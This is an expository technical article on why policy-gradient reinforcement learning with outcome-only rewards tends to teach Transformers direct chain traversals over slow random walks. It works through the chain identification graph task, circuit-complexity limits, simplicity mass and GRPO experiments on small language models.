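# The implicit bias of policy gradient toward efficient algorithms in Transformers

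## Policy gradient, step-by-step generation and implicit bias

Policy gradient is a family of reinforcement learning methods. A scoring rule gives each of a model's outputs a reward, and the method shifts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. Developers use these methods to train language models on mathematics and programming problems, where the model writes intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a direct procedure and one full of detours get the same reward if both reach the correct answer. The implicit bias of policy gradient toward efficient algorithms is the tendency of this training, under certain conditions, to settle on a direct procedure anyway.

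### Generating text one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. The complete sample, from the prompt to the final answer, is called a rollout.

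Most current language models are Transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In attention, the central operation, each position in the sequence has a vector, which a layer multiplies by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and the key of every earlier position. It then converts these scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. Later positions get no weight, so a prediction depends only on tokens already present.

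Attention therefore lets the model look up information in its input. If the current token names a town and the prompt lists roads, a layer can put nearly all its attention weight on the road that leaves that town, making the town at the other end the likely next token.

After the last layer the model holds one number for each vocabulary item, the item's logit. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

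p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy example. After "The dog chased", a model with a three-word vocabulary has logits of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and dividing them by their sum, 11.22, gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference of their logits, so softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero or one. With two tokens, a probability of 0.99 requires a gap of about 4.6 between the logits, and 0.9999 requires about 9.2. The probability approaches one only as this gap grows without limit.

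A chain of thought is useful because each generated token becomes input for the next pass through the model's layers. A model may solve a problem in twenty passes that it cannot solve in one, provided that each pass produces a usable intermediate result.

### The expected reward and its gradient

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here the policy is the language model and the actions are tokens. The probability of a whole rollout τ is the product of the probabilities of its generated tokens, and training tries to maximise the expected reward

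J(θ) = E[ r(τ) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, r(τ) is the reward, and the average runs over prompts and over the rollouts that the model samples for them. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, J is simply the probability that the model answers correctly.

To climb this function one needs its gradient. The reward of a given rollout does not depend on θ; only the rollout's probability p(τ) does. And since the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, one can write ∇p(τ) as p(τ) ∇log p(τ). Substituting this gives the formula that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, derives at length:

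∇J(θ) = E[ r(τ) ∇log p(τ) ]

The probability of a rollout τ is the product of its token probabilities, so ∇log p(τ) is a sum with one term per generated token. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples rollouts, multiplies each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, averages the results, and takes a step in that direction.

In the toy vocabulary, suppose that "cat" earns a reward of 1 and the other words earn nothing. The gradient of log p("cat") with respect to the three logits is 1 − 0.659 = 0.341 for "cat", −0.242 for "ball" and −0.099 for "car", so each sampled "cat" raises its own logit and lowers the others. The model samples "cat" with probability 0.659, so the expected push on its logit is 0.659 × 0.341, or about 0.225. If only "car" earns the reward, the push per success is larger, at 0.901, but the model samples "car" with probability 0.099, so the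 expected push is only about 0.089. As the probability of success falls towards zero, so does the expected gradient, and a model that rarely samples the right answer learns very little.

The sampled gradient is noisy, so most implementations subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each rollout's reward before multiplying it by ∇log p(τ). This leaves the expected gradient unchanged because ∇log p(τ) averages to zero over the model's own samples. The difference between the reward and the baseline is called the advantage. The update makes rollouts that did better than the baseline more likely and those that did worse less likely.

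### Rewards that depend only on the answer

An outcome reward depends only on a rollout's final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, named training in which a program checks the answer reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The program replaces the reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. According to *ReAPO* (2026), the most popular algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question. To compute each answer's advantage, it subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

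*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-known demonstration of the method, used groups of 16 answers. If 4 are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, no answer differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. The developers rewarded only correct answers and putting the reasoning and answer between the right tags, "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

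Averaged over all the rollouts a model might produce, the policy gradient weights each token by the probability that a rollout which takes that step ends correctly. Given enough samples, a step that lowers the chance of success therefore becomes less likely. *RISE* (2026) observes that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, and concludes that the gradient cannot distinguish helpful steps from irrelevant or harmful ones. That conclusion is right for a single rollout, but not for the average over rollouts.

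A detour does not change the chance of ending correctly if the model always recovers from it. If a model solves a problem by a 3-step route with probability p, by a 300-step route with probability q, and otherwise fails, its expected reward is p + q. This equals 1 whether the model takes the short route 90% of the time and the long route 10% of the time, or the reverse.

Other training objectives do break the tie between routes. Reinforcement learning often rewards shorter routes explicitly by discounting late rewards by a factor γ for every step that passes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.97 after 3 steps and 0.05 after 300. Language-model training normally sets γ to 1 because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, it optimises the response as a whole. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base model, the model as it stood before reinforcement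 learning. *Tulu 3* includes such a penalty, which gives an advantage to whichever route the base model was already more likely to take, but much of the later work on reasoning leaves it out. Without a discount or a penalty, the objective does not depend on length. Responses do not necessarily get shorter during training either. Those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that *DeepSeek-R1* trained by reinforcement learning alone, grew steadily longer as its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

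### Implicit bias

When many solutions score equally well on an objective, something else determines which one training reaches. Explicit regularisation influences this by adding a term to the objective, such as a penalty on large parameters. Even without such a term, training may favour some solutions over others because of the parameters it starts from and how it updates them, a tendency called implicit bias. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes implicit bias as a leading explanation of why neural networks with far more parameters than training examples still do well on new data.

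The smallest example needs one equation in two unknowns:

x + 2y = 5

Infinitely many pairs (x, y) solve x + 2y = 5, among them (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Suppose we run gradient descent from (0, 0) on the loss ½(x + 2y − 5)². The gradient at any point is the current error times the vector (1, 2), so the iterates stay on the line y = 2x. With a step size of 0.1 they go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), halving the error each time, and converge to (1, 2). This is the solution closest to zero, with a norm (the length of the vector) of about 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0), even though the loss has no term that favors a small norm. The same happens with more equations and more unknowns, as long as the unknowns outnumber the equations. The general reason, given in *Direction Matters* (2020), is that every gradient is a combination of the data vectors,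 so the part of the parameters at right angles to the data never changes.

The solution reached depends on both the starting point and the algorithm. From (4, 0), gradient descent ends at (4.2, 0.4), the solution nearest to that start. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one unknown at a time, can begin at (0, 0), raise x until the equation holds, and stop at (5, 0). *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) makes the same point about least-squares problems in general. An implicit bias belongs to an algorithm together with a starting point, and the objective alone does not determine it. In other settings, theorists have found biases towards classifiers with the widest margin or matrices of low rank.

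Proofs about implicit bias usually replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the parameters move along a smooth curve. For a loss L the rule is dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and for an expected reward it is dθ/dt = ∇J(θ), where ∇J is the exact gradient, not an estimate from samples. In the example, gradient flow from zero follows x = 1 − exp(−5t) and y = 2x, and converges to the same point (1, 2). Gradient flow makes trajectories much easier to analyse, but it ignores sampling noise, which is considerable in reinforcement learning.

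The data in the equation are fixed, but a model trained with policy gradient generates its own data, and each parameter update changes which rollouts it will sample next. The more often the model tries a procedure, the more of the reinforcement that procedure gets.

### Three meanings of "efficient"

The minimum-norm solution is efficient in the sense that it fits the data with small parameters. An interpretability researcher might instead call a procedure efficient when a small circuit can carry it out, meaning that one pass through the model needs few components or layers. For chains of thought, the natural measure of efficiency is the number of steps the model generates before it answers.

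These measures can disagree. A model that gives the answer immediately generates as few tokens as possible, but it must do the whole computation in a single pass, which may require a much larger circuit. Going straight along a road and backtracking constantly along it may take the same one-layer network with different numbers in its matrices, in which case circuit size does not distinguish the two. Parameter size is also an awkward measure, because a softmax model can make any procedure nearly certain only by making its logits large. A proof that training favours small parameters would not by itself show that it favours short chains of thought. From here on, "efficient" without qualification means needing few generated steps.

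If a Transformer can solve a task either directly or by wandering until it hits the answer, and training rewards both equally based on the outcome, which procedure does policy gradient learn, and what in the starting model and training data determines this? Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues posed the question in its present form in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026), using a graph task that a one-layer Transformer can solve either way. They proved that an idealised policy gradient learns the direct procedure when enough training examples are short, but leaves the model almost unchanged for an exponentially long time when all of them are long.

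## A graph task that can be solved quickly or slowly

The chain identification task of Ran-Milo and colleagues uses a directed graph, a set of points (vertices) with one-way arrows (edges) between them. The graph consists of two separate chains of n vertices each. The model gets the edges in shuffled order, followed by a starting vertex, and must output the last vertex of that vertex's chain.

### The rules

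Take n = 4, with the chains 3 → 7 → 1 → 5 and 8 → 2 → 6 → 4, and let 3 be the starting vertex. The prompt might be

(2,6) (7,1) (8,2) (1,5) (6,4) (3,7) 3

Each edge is a single token. The vocabulary has one token for each of the 2n vertices and one for each ordered pair of vertices, which makes 8 + 64 = 72 tokens here. The order of the edges doesn't matter because the model has no information about positions. The starting vertex has to come last because the model predicts each new token from the previous token and the edges.

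The model then generates tokens, with no limit on their number, until it produces the end of either chain (here 5 or 4), which is its answer. The outcome reward is 1 if the answer is the end of the starting vertex's chain (5) and 0 if it is the end of the other chain (4).

To make an instance, a program splits the vertices at random into two ordered chains, picks one chain by a fair coin toss, and draws the starting position from a distribution Q over the first n − 1 positions. Q determines how many edges lie between the start and the answer, and is the only thing that differs between data distributions.

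A forward step goes to the next vertex in the chain, a backward step to the previous vertex, and a switch step to any vertex of the other chain. In the example, the rollout 7, 3, 7, 1, 5 consists of a forward step, a backward step and three more forward steps, and it still earns a reward of 1. The rollout 7, 6, 4 goes forward, switches chains, then goes forward to the wrong end and earns 0. A second switch can undo the first, as in 7, 6, 1, 5, which earns 1. The model could also jump from 3 to 1 within a chain, repeat a vertex or output an edge token. A rollout with only forward steps, here 7, 1, 5, is a chain traversal, which is the efficient solution.

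### Why the model cannot answer at once

A model that output 5 immediately, without walking the chain, would be even more efficient. A single attention layer can find the ends of both chains, since each end has an arrow going in and none coming out, and guessing between them gives an expected reward of about ½. Identifying which end belongs to the starting vertex is harder. Theorem 1 of Ran-Milo and colleagues shows that, for any fixed number of layers, there are chain lengths at which no Transformer that must give the answer as its first token gets every instance right, unless the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal.

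A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates that computes an output from input bits. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is how long the computation takes when gates work in parallel. In both classes, circuit size may grow only polynomially with input length.

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and a gate can take any number of inputs.
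- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is strictly larger, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have since proved another separation, VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. That result does not settle whether TC⁰ equals NC¹.

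A Transformer that answers immediately can compute only what TC⁰ circuits can. Each layer multiplies and adds numbers, and threshold circuits can add up a long list of short numbers in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers needs only constant depth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved this limit for Transformers whose numbers have a bit length proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and attributed it to the architecture doing as much as possible in parallel. Ran-Milo and colleagues assume the same precision. More precise numbers would probably not help, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the limit to precision far beyond anything practical.

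The proof that the chain task is too hard for TC⁰ uses reductions. A reduction translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If a constant-depth circuit can do the translation, a constant-depth solution to the second problem gives one for the first.

The starting point is the word problem on S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The problem is to decide whether applying a given list of these permutations in order returns every object to its original position. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) recounts David Barrington's 1989 proof that this problem is NC¹-complete, which means that every problem in NC¹ reduces to it.

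The next problem, ORD, asks whether one can get from a vertex s to a vertex t along a single directed path. A series of shuffles of five objects can be drawn as a graph of such paths, with five points for the positions before the first shuffle and five more after each shuffle. An arrow runs from each position to wherever its object goes next, so the arrows form five separate paths, each running from an object's first position to its last. The proof that the word problem reduces to ORD is less direct. It uses the facts that the word problem needs only logarithmic memory and that ORD is complete for problems of that kind.

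To turn ORD into the chain task, Ran-Milo and colleagues make two copies of the path and cross them over just after t. Suppose the path is 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 and t is 2. Writing the second copy with primes, the crossed chains are

1 → 2 → 3′ → 4′ and 1′ → 2′ → 3 → 4

A walk from 1 passes through 2, crosses over and ends at 4′, while a walk from 3 starts beyond the crossing and ends at 4. We can therefore tell from the walk's endpoint whether t lay ahead of s. If t is the last vertex, there is nothing to cross and the answer is always yes. A fixed-depth Transformer that solved every instance of the chain task would thus solve ORD, the word problem and everything else in NC¹ within TC⁰.

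The result also covers models that write a fixed number of intermediate tokens. With T tokens and a vocabulary of size |Σ|, there are |Σ|ᵀ possible sequences. If T is constant, a circuit of polynomial size can check all of them in parallel and keep the one the model would produce. So the number of steps must grow with n, although the proof does not show that it must grow as fast as n.

### How much Theorem 1 rules out

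The theorem is weaker than "cannot solve the task" suggests. The circuit argument shows only that, at infinitely many chain lengths, the model's most probable answer is wrong on at least one instance. On that instance the correct answer has probability at most ½. With starting positions spread evenly, there are (2n)! × (n − 1) equally likely instances, so the bound on the expected reward is

reward ≤ 1 − 1 / ((2n)! × 2(n − 1))

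For n = 4 the shortfall is one part in 241,920. For n = 11, where a full chain has ten edges, it is about 4 × 10⁻²³, far too small for any experiment to detect.

The true limit is almost certainly much lower. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) found that, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, constant-depth Transformers cannot tell with any nontrivial accuracy whether two vertices of an arbitrary graph are connected. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) studied the word problem on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, a model of fixed depth and size outputs the correct product on long inputs with probability barely above 1/60, the rate of random guessing.

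Renaming vertices also tightens the bound for the chain task itself. A random renaming turns any instance into a random instance with the same starting position. Suppose that, averaged over renamings, a model beat a coin toss by some small margin at every starting position. A circuit could then run the model on many renamed copies in parallel and take the majority answer, which would solve every instance within TC⁰. So if the classes differ, there are chain lengths at which every fixed-depth model does hardly better than a coin toss from at least one starting position. Each position comes up with probability 1/(n − 1), which raises the lower bound on the shortfall in reward from 1/(2n)! to about 1/(2n).

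Even this tighter bound applies only when the model's depth stays fixed as chains grow. A deeper model can get around it. One layer could find the vertex two places ahead of each vertex, the next layer the vertex four places ahead, and so on, so a chain of a thousand edges would need only about ten doublings. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) proved that a logarithmic number of layers is also enough for a related task, answering questions with a tree structure, and that a constant number is not. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) puts the logarithm at 16 to 20 for contexts of 64,000 to a million tokens, and large language models have more layers than that. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that such a model needs a chain of thought for chains of ordinary length. It matters more for the one-layer Transformers in the rest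 of the theory.

### The fast solution

One layer is enough if the model is allowed to take steps. In this simplified layer, one matrix holds an attention score for every pair of tokens. A second, the value matrix, specifies how much each attended token adds to the logit of every possible next token.

Suppose the current vertex is 7 in the example above. Three attention scores matter:

- α, for the edge that leaves the current vertex, (7,1)
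- β, for the edge that enters it, (3,7)
- γ, for every other edge

For Proposition 1, Ran-Milo and colleagues set α = n and β = γ = 0, and let each edge add a large amount to the logit of the vertex it points to. At vertex 7, attention selects the edge (7,1), which makes 1 the likely next token. At vertex 1, it selects (1,5), the model outputs 5, and the rollout ends. The model thus traverses the chain, and larger values bring the reward arbitrarily close to 1.

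With limited precision the values cannot grow forever, so the model always has a small chance of taking a wrong turn. For n = 11, 8-bit numbers are enough to keep the chance of ever leaving the path below about 3 × 10⁻²³. This is slightly less than 4 × 10⁻²³, the minimum error of a one-step model under the formula above. Ran-Milo and colleagues needed this comparison because the bound on the one-step model's accuracy is too close to 1 to show on its own that taking steps helps. They prove that for long enough chains the traversal's error is always smaller than the one-step model's, provided that the precision lets values grow faster than n.

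### The slow solution

The same architecture can also solve the task slowly. For any number of steps k, there is a one-layer Transformer that earns a reward arbitrarily close to 1 but almost always takes more than k steps (Proposition 2). The construction uses linear attention, which skips the softmax over attention scores and so allows negative weights.

Each edge now adds its attention weight to the logit of the vertex it leaves and subtracts it from the logit of the vertex it points to. Let α = −20, β = 20.4 and γ = 0. At a vertex in the middle of a chain, the outgoing edge has weight −20, which raises the next vertex's logit to 20. The incoming edge has weight 20.4, which raises the previous vertex's logit to 20.4. Together, the two edges lower the current vertex's logit to −40.4, so the model almost never stays there. Every other token has a logit of 0.

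The gap of 0.4 between the two neighbours makes a backward step about 1.5 times as likely as a forward step, so their probabilities are roughly 0.6 and 0.4. With n = 11 there are about 500 other tokens, each hundreds of millions of times less likely than a forward step, so their combined probability at each step is around one in a million or less.

This model tends to move away from the answer but still almost always reaches it. The first vertex of a chain has no incoming edge, so from there the model almost certainly steps forward. As long as it moves only between neighbours, it cannot reach the end of the other chain, and it eventually takes enough forward steps in a row to reach the end of its own. It can answer wrongly only if it jumps to a vertex that is not a neighbour, and the chance of any such jump during a whole rollout from the first vertex is less than one in a thousand. The expected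 reward is therefore above 0.999.

### The cost of wandering

Ignoring the rare jumps, the slow model performs a random walk. It moves forward with probability p and backward with probability q = 1 − p, except at the first vertex, where it always moves forward. Ran-Milo and colleagues derive the expected number of steps from the first vertex to the end of a chain with N edges:

N / (p − q) + 2pq / (p − q)² × [ (q/p)ᴺ − 1 ]

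The paper states the formula for p > q, but the derivation holds whenever p and q differ. With ten edges, a chain traversal takes 10 steps. For p = 0.6, the formula gives 50 − 11.8, or about 38 steps. For p = 0.4, the first term is −50 and the second is 680, for a total of about 630 steps.

| Probability of a forward step | Expected steps, 10 edges | Expected steps, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
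| 0.6 | 38 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 400 |
| 0.4 | 630 | 39,800 |
| 0.2 | 932,000 | 977 billion |

(For p = 0.5 the formula would divide by zero, and the expected number of steps is N².)

The total number of steps explodes when p is below one half because the expected number needed to get past each edge for the first time keeps growing along the path. The first edge always takes one step. At any later vertex, the walk may step back, and it must then cross the previous edge again before it can make another attempt. If one edge takes u steps on average, the next takes (1 + qu)/p. With p = 0.6, the sequence runs 1, 2.3, 3.2, 3.8 and levels off at 5, so each further edge adds at most 5 steps. With p = 0.4, it runs 1, 4, 8.5, 15.3 and keeps growing by a factor of at least 1.5. The tenth edge alone takes about 226 steps, more than a third of the total.

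The fast and slow solutions earn equal reward only because there is no time limit. If generation stopped after 100 tokens and unfinished rollouts earned nothing, the walk with p = 0.4 would lose most of its reward on ten-edge chains, while the traversal would lose none.

For their theorems about training, Ran-Milo and colleagues use a more restricted version of the model. The value matrix is fixed so that every edge adds its attention weight to the logits of both its vertices. The model can output only vertices, and never the same vertex twice in a row. Both solutions are still possible under these restrictions, and they can differ in β alone. With α = 20 and γ = 0, setting β to 0 gives the chain traversal, and setting β to 20.4 gives the walk that steps backward 60% of the time. With n = 11, both earn an expected reward above 0.9999 from any starting position, so the reward barely distinguishes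 between them.

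## Why training needs short examples

Policy gradient can learn the chain traversal only if some training examples start reasonably near the end of their chain.

Ran-Milo and colleagues measure the supply of short examples by simplicity mass. The s-simplicity mass of a training set is the probability that the starting vertex lies within s edges of the end of its chain. If Q(k) is the probability of starting at the k-th vertex, this mass is

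Q(n − s) + Q(n − s + 1) + … + Q(n − 1)

With n = 11 and starting positions spread evenly, the 1-simplicity mass is 0.1 and the 3-simplicity mass is 0.3. If every example starts at the first vertex, ten edges from the end, the s-simplicity mass is zero for every s below 10.

### When every chain is long

Theorem 3 is about training sets in which every example starts more than a fixed fraction a of the chain length from the end. In the terms above, the s-simplicity mass is zero for s = an, rounded up. With a = ½ and n = 100, every start is more than 50 edges away. The theorem states that, for some constant κ > 0 that does not depend on n,

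TV(rollouts at time t, rollouts at time 0) < ε for every t < ε² exp(κn)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With ε = 0.01, the probability of any outcome, such as the model answering correctly or taking fewer than 20 steps, changes by less than one percentage point before that time, for test examples of any length. Time here is gradient-flow time, and with a fixed step size it corresponds to an exponential number of updates. The constant κ depends on a and on the base model, which must prefer forward to backward steps by a fixed margin and must switch chains with at least a fixed probability.

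Training needs short examples because of long jumps, which are moves that change the distance to the end of the chain by two or more. The model treats all distant vertices alike, so a long jump is equally likely to land on either chain. After a long jump, the rollout has a 50% chance of ending on the right chain, whatever the model's parameters, so only rollouts without one can have a better chance.

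Suppose the model has a 10% chance of making a long jump at each step and otherwise steps forward. From a distance of 50, it reaches the end without a jump with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Its expected reward is ½ + ½ × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.503. The last column of the table shows how much the expected reward would rise if training cut the chance of a jump to 9%.

| Distance to the end | Chance of no long jump | Expected reward | Gain from cutting the risk to 9% |
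|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.503 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50001 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 200 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.5000000004 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |

At a distance of 200, half of all rollouts still earn the reward. But success barely depends on the steps the model took, so reinforcing the successful rollouts teaches it almost nothing.

The model in the theorem can also step backward, so the proof needs a more general bound. Let h be the probability that a rollout contains a long jump. If each step has a jump probability of at least q, a rollout that starts at least a·n edges from the end avoids long jumps with probability 1 − h ≤ (1 − q)^(a·n). The derivative of h with respect to a parameter equals the covariance between whether a jump occurs and the sum of the derivatives of log p over the rollout's steps. A covariance is at most the product of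 the two standard deviations. The first is √(h(1 − h)), which shrinks exponentially with n because 1 − h does. The second grows no faster than √n, because the expected number of steps before a jump or the end of a chain is at most proportional to n. The product, and therefore the derivative, shrinks exponentially as chains get longer.

A flat gradient could become steeper if the jump risk fell, but only the gradient can lower that risk. Ran-Milo and colleagues show that the parameters drift too slowly to escape the flat region within the stated time.

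The paper's proof has a minor error here. It uses a lower bound of order 1/n on the jump risk, but (1 − 1/n)ⁿ tends to about 0.37 as n grows, not to zero as the argument requires. This is easy to fix, because the paper assumes that the base model switches chains with at least a fixed probability. Nearly all switches are long jumps, so the jump risk has a lower bound that does not depend on n.

### The gap between short and long examples

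By Theorem 2, a model given enough short examples does learn to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every vertex, after a training time of order n²/(cε²). Here c is the simplicity mass at some fixed distance s, so halving the share of short examples doubles the bound on training time.

The theorem also requires the simplicity mass at distance a·n to be c, the same as at distance s. This is possible only if no example starts more than s but at most a·n edges from the end. With s = 3, a = ½ and n = 100, every example must start either at most 3 edges or more than 50 edges from the end.

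This gap lets the proof treat the two groups separately. On the short examples, the gradient favours forward steps over backward steps and jumps, and the proof gives a lower bound on the size of this effect. The long examples might have the opposite effect, but their contribution to the gradient is exponentially small. Examples of intermediate length could contribute enough to matter, and the proof does not establish in which direction.

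Ran-Milo and colleagues call the condition "likely an artifact of our proof technique", and their experiments support this view. They trained one-layer Transformers with starting positions spread evenly over the whole chain, using sampled rollouts and training the value matrix as well. The models answered 100% of test examples correctly for n = 4 and n = 8, and 99.3% for n = 12. The table also supports this view, since at a 10% jump risk an example at distance 10 gives about four times the gain of an example at distance 1.

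In this task, short examples can be enough by themselves. With n = 12, a model trained only on starts within four edges of the end solved every test example, including those that started eleven edges away. Each training example shuffles the vertices into new chains, so every vertex sometimes appears near an end, and the model can learn the forward step from each one. The reverse experiment used n = 5 and tested only the longest examples, which start at the first vertex. Models did better on these when their training set also included shorter examples.

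The two theorems do not cover every training set. If the shortest examples have length √n, then for large n Theorem 2 does not apply because √n exceeds any fixed distance s, and Theorem 3 does not apply because √n is less than any fixed fraction of n. With n = 10,000 and a 10% jump risk, the probability of reaching the end without a jump is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ from 100 edges away and about 10⁻²²⁹ from 5,000 edges away. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that simple examples are sufficient and necessary, but they have proved this only for the two extremes.

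### Tests on language models

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested whether larger models also need short examples, using systems of equations in which a variable can depend on two others. A prompt lists equations for 15 variables in shuffled order, such as x₂ = x₄ + 1 and x₇ = x₂ + x₄. Arithmetic is modulo 2, so every value is 0 or 1. Given x₄ = 1, the model has to find x₇, which is 1. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest chain of dependencies behind the answer, which is 2 in this example and 14 in the hardest problems.

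The experiments used two general-purpose models of about three billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with 800 updates of GRPO. The reward depended on the final answer and the output format. The Hard-15 training set had only the hardest problems. Mixed-15 had equal shares of every difficulty, and Mixed-10 left out problems with chains of ten or more. Each trained model then answered 1,000 of the hardest problems.

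A second test used a model with 100 million parameters, already trained on worked solutions to arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. The hardest problems in this test had 20 operations. The full mix contained problems with 10 to 20 operations and the partial mix contained problems with 10 to 17, so even the easiest had as many operations as the longest problems in the model's earlier training.

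| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B: accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: accuracy | 100M model: solved within 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% | 43.15% |
| Full mix | 96.2% | 99.3% | 84.77% |
| Mix without the hardest | 91.6% | 98.6% | 78.68% |

Guessing would score 50% for the two larger models, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points over 1,000 guesses. Their scores of 52.9% and 50.2% are therefore hardly distinguishable from chance. Training on the hardest problems alone left both models unable to solve them. After training on a mix that excluded those problems, both solved more than 90% of them.

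Arithmetic modulo 2 makes these problems behave much like long chains in the graph task, because one wrong step flips the answer and a second wrong step can flip it back. If each step in a single chain is wrong with probability 10%, the final answer is right 90% of the time with one step, but only about 52% of the time with 14 steps (½ + ½ × 0.8¹⁴). GRPO would still have reward differences to learn from, since eight answers that are each right about half the time are all right or all wrong in less than 1% of groups, but those differences would have little to do with the reasoning.

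The figures for the smaller model are pass@128 scores, which count a problem as solved if at least one of 128 sampled answers is right. A model that gets a problem right once in 200 tries would pass it 47% of the time, so the score of 43.15% (85 of the 197 test problems) is compatible with very low accuracy on a single try. The scores are still useful for comparing training sets, and the full mix raised the number of solved problems to 167.

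Training on several difficulty levels did little good when all of them were hard. To test whether variety alone could explain the benefit of a mix, Ran-Milo and colleagues compared training sets with the same number of difficulty levels and the same share of the hardest problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 96.8% after training on levels 5, 10 and 15, but 52.9% after levels 13, 14 and 15. The smaller model scored 80.20% after training on problems with 10, 13, 17 and 20 operations, and 48.22% after 17, 18, 19 and 20.

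Unlike in the graph task, training only on very simple equation problems did not prepare a model for the hardest ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues leave open how much of the range of difficulty a training set must cover.

### Short for whom

Whether a problem is short enough depends on what the model can already do. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tests this in controlled experiments but does not prove a theorem. The experiments used GRPO to train a small pre-trained model on word problems from four ranges of difficulty. The model could already solve problems of up to 10 operations. Training on 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 both within that range and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. Problems of 7 to 10 operations were too easy to extend what the model could solve, and problems of 17 to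 20 were too hard. The paper calls the productive range the model's "edge of competence".

The edge also depends on the base model's skills. Another experiment moved the problems to an unfamiliar setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to the new setting if 0.1% or less of the pre-training data came from it. When the share was 1%, all of it two-operation problems, the model could solve problems of up to 20 operations there after reinforcement learning.

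A formula from Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, helps to explain why such an edge exists. In their task, a prompt lists L operations, and a one-layer Transformer must apply them in order to a starting state, writing down the state after each. There are d possible states. A fixed part of the network already performs any single operation correctly, so training only has to teach the attention layer which operation comes next. Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated one. Once the correct operation stands out clearly from the others in the prompt, the expected reward is approximately

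1/d + (1 − 1/d) Δᴸ

and its gradient is proportional to Δᴸ(1 − Δ). With d = 2 and Δ = 0.9, the first expression is the one behind the table of jump risks. The gradient is small when the problem is too long for the model's current reliability, because Δᴸ is small. It is small again when the model has mastered the step, because 1 − Δ is small.

Huang and colleagues prove, as a counterpart to Theorem 3, that when problems are long and the attention layer is untrained, the reward is about 1/d and the gradient is exponentially small in L. They also prove that supervised training on the correct intermediate states overcomes this difficulty. The difficulty therefore comes from length combined with feedback that comes only at the end.

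They also show why the spacing of difficulties matters. If the lengths in a mix increase by a moderate factor, performance on each length starts to improve while the previous length still provides a useful gradient. If the factor is very large, the reward on the longer problems stays flat until training on the shorter ones has pushed Δ extremely close to 1, and then it rises abruptly.

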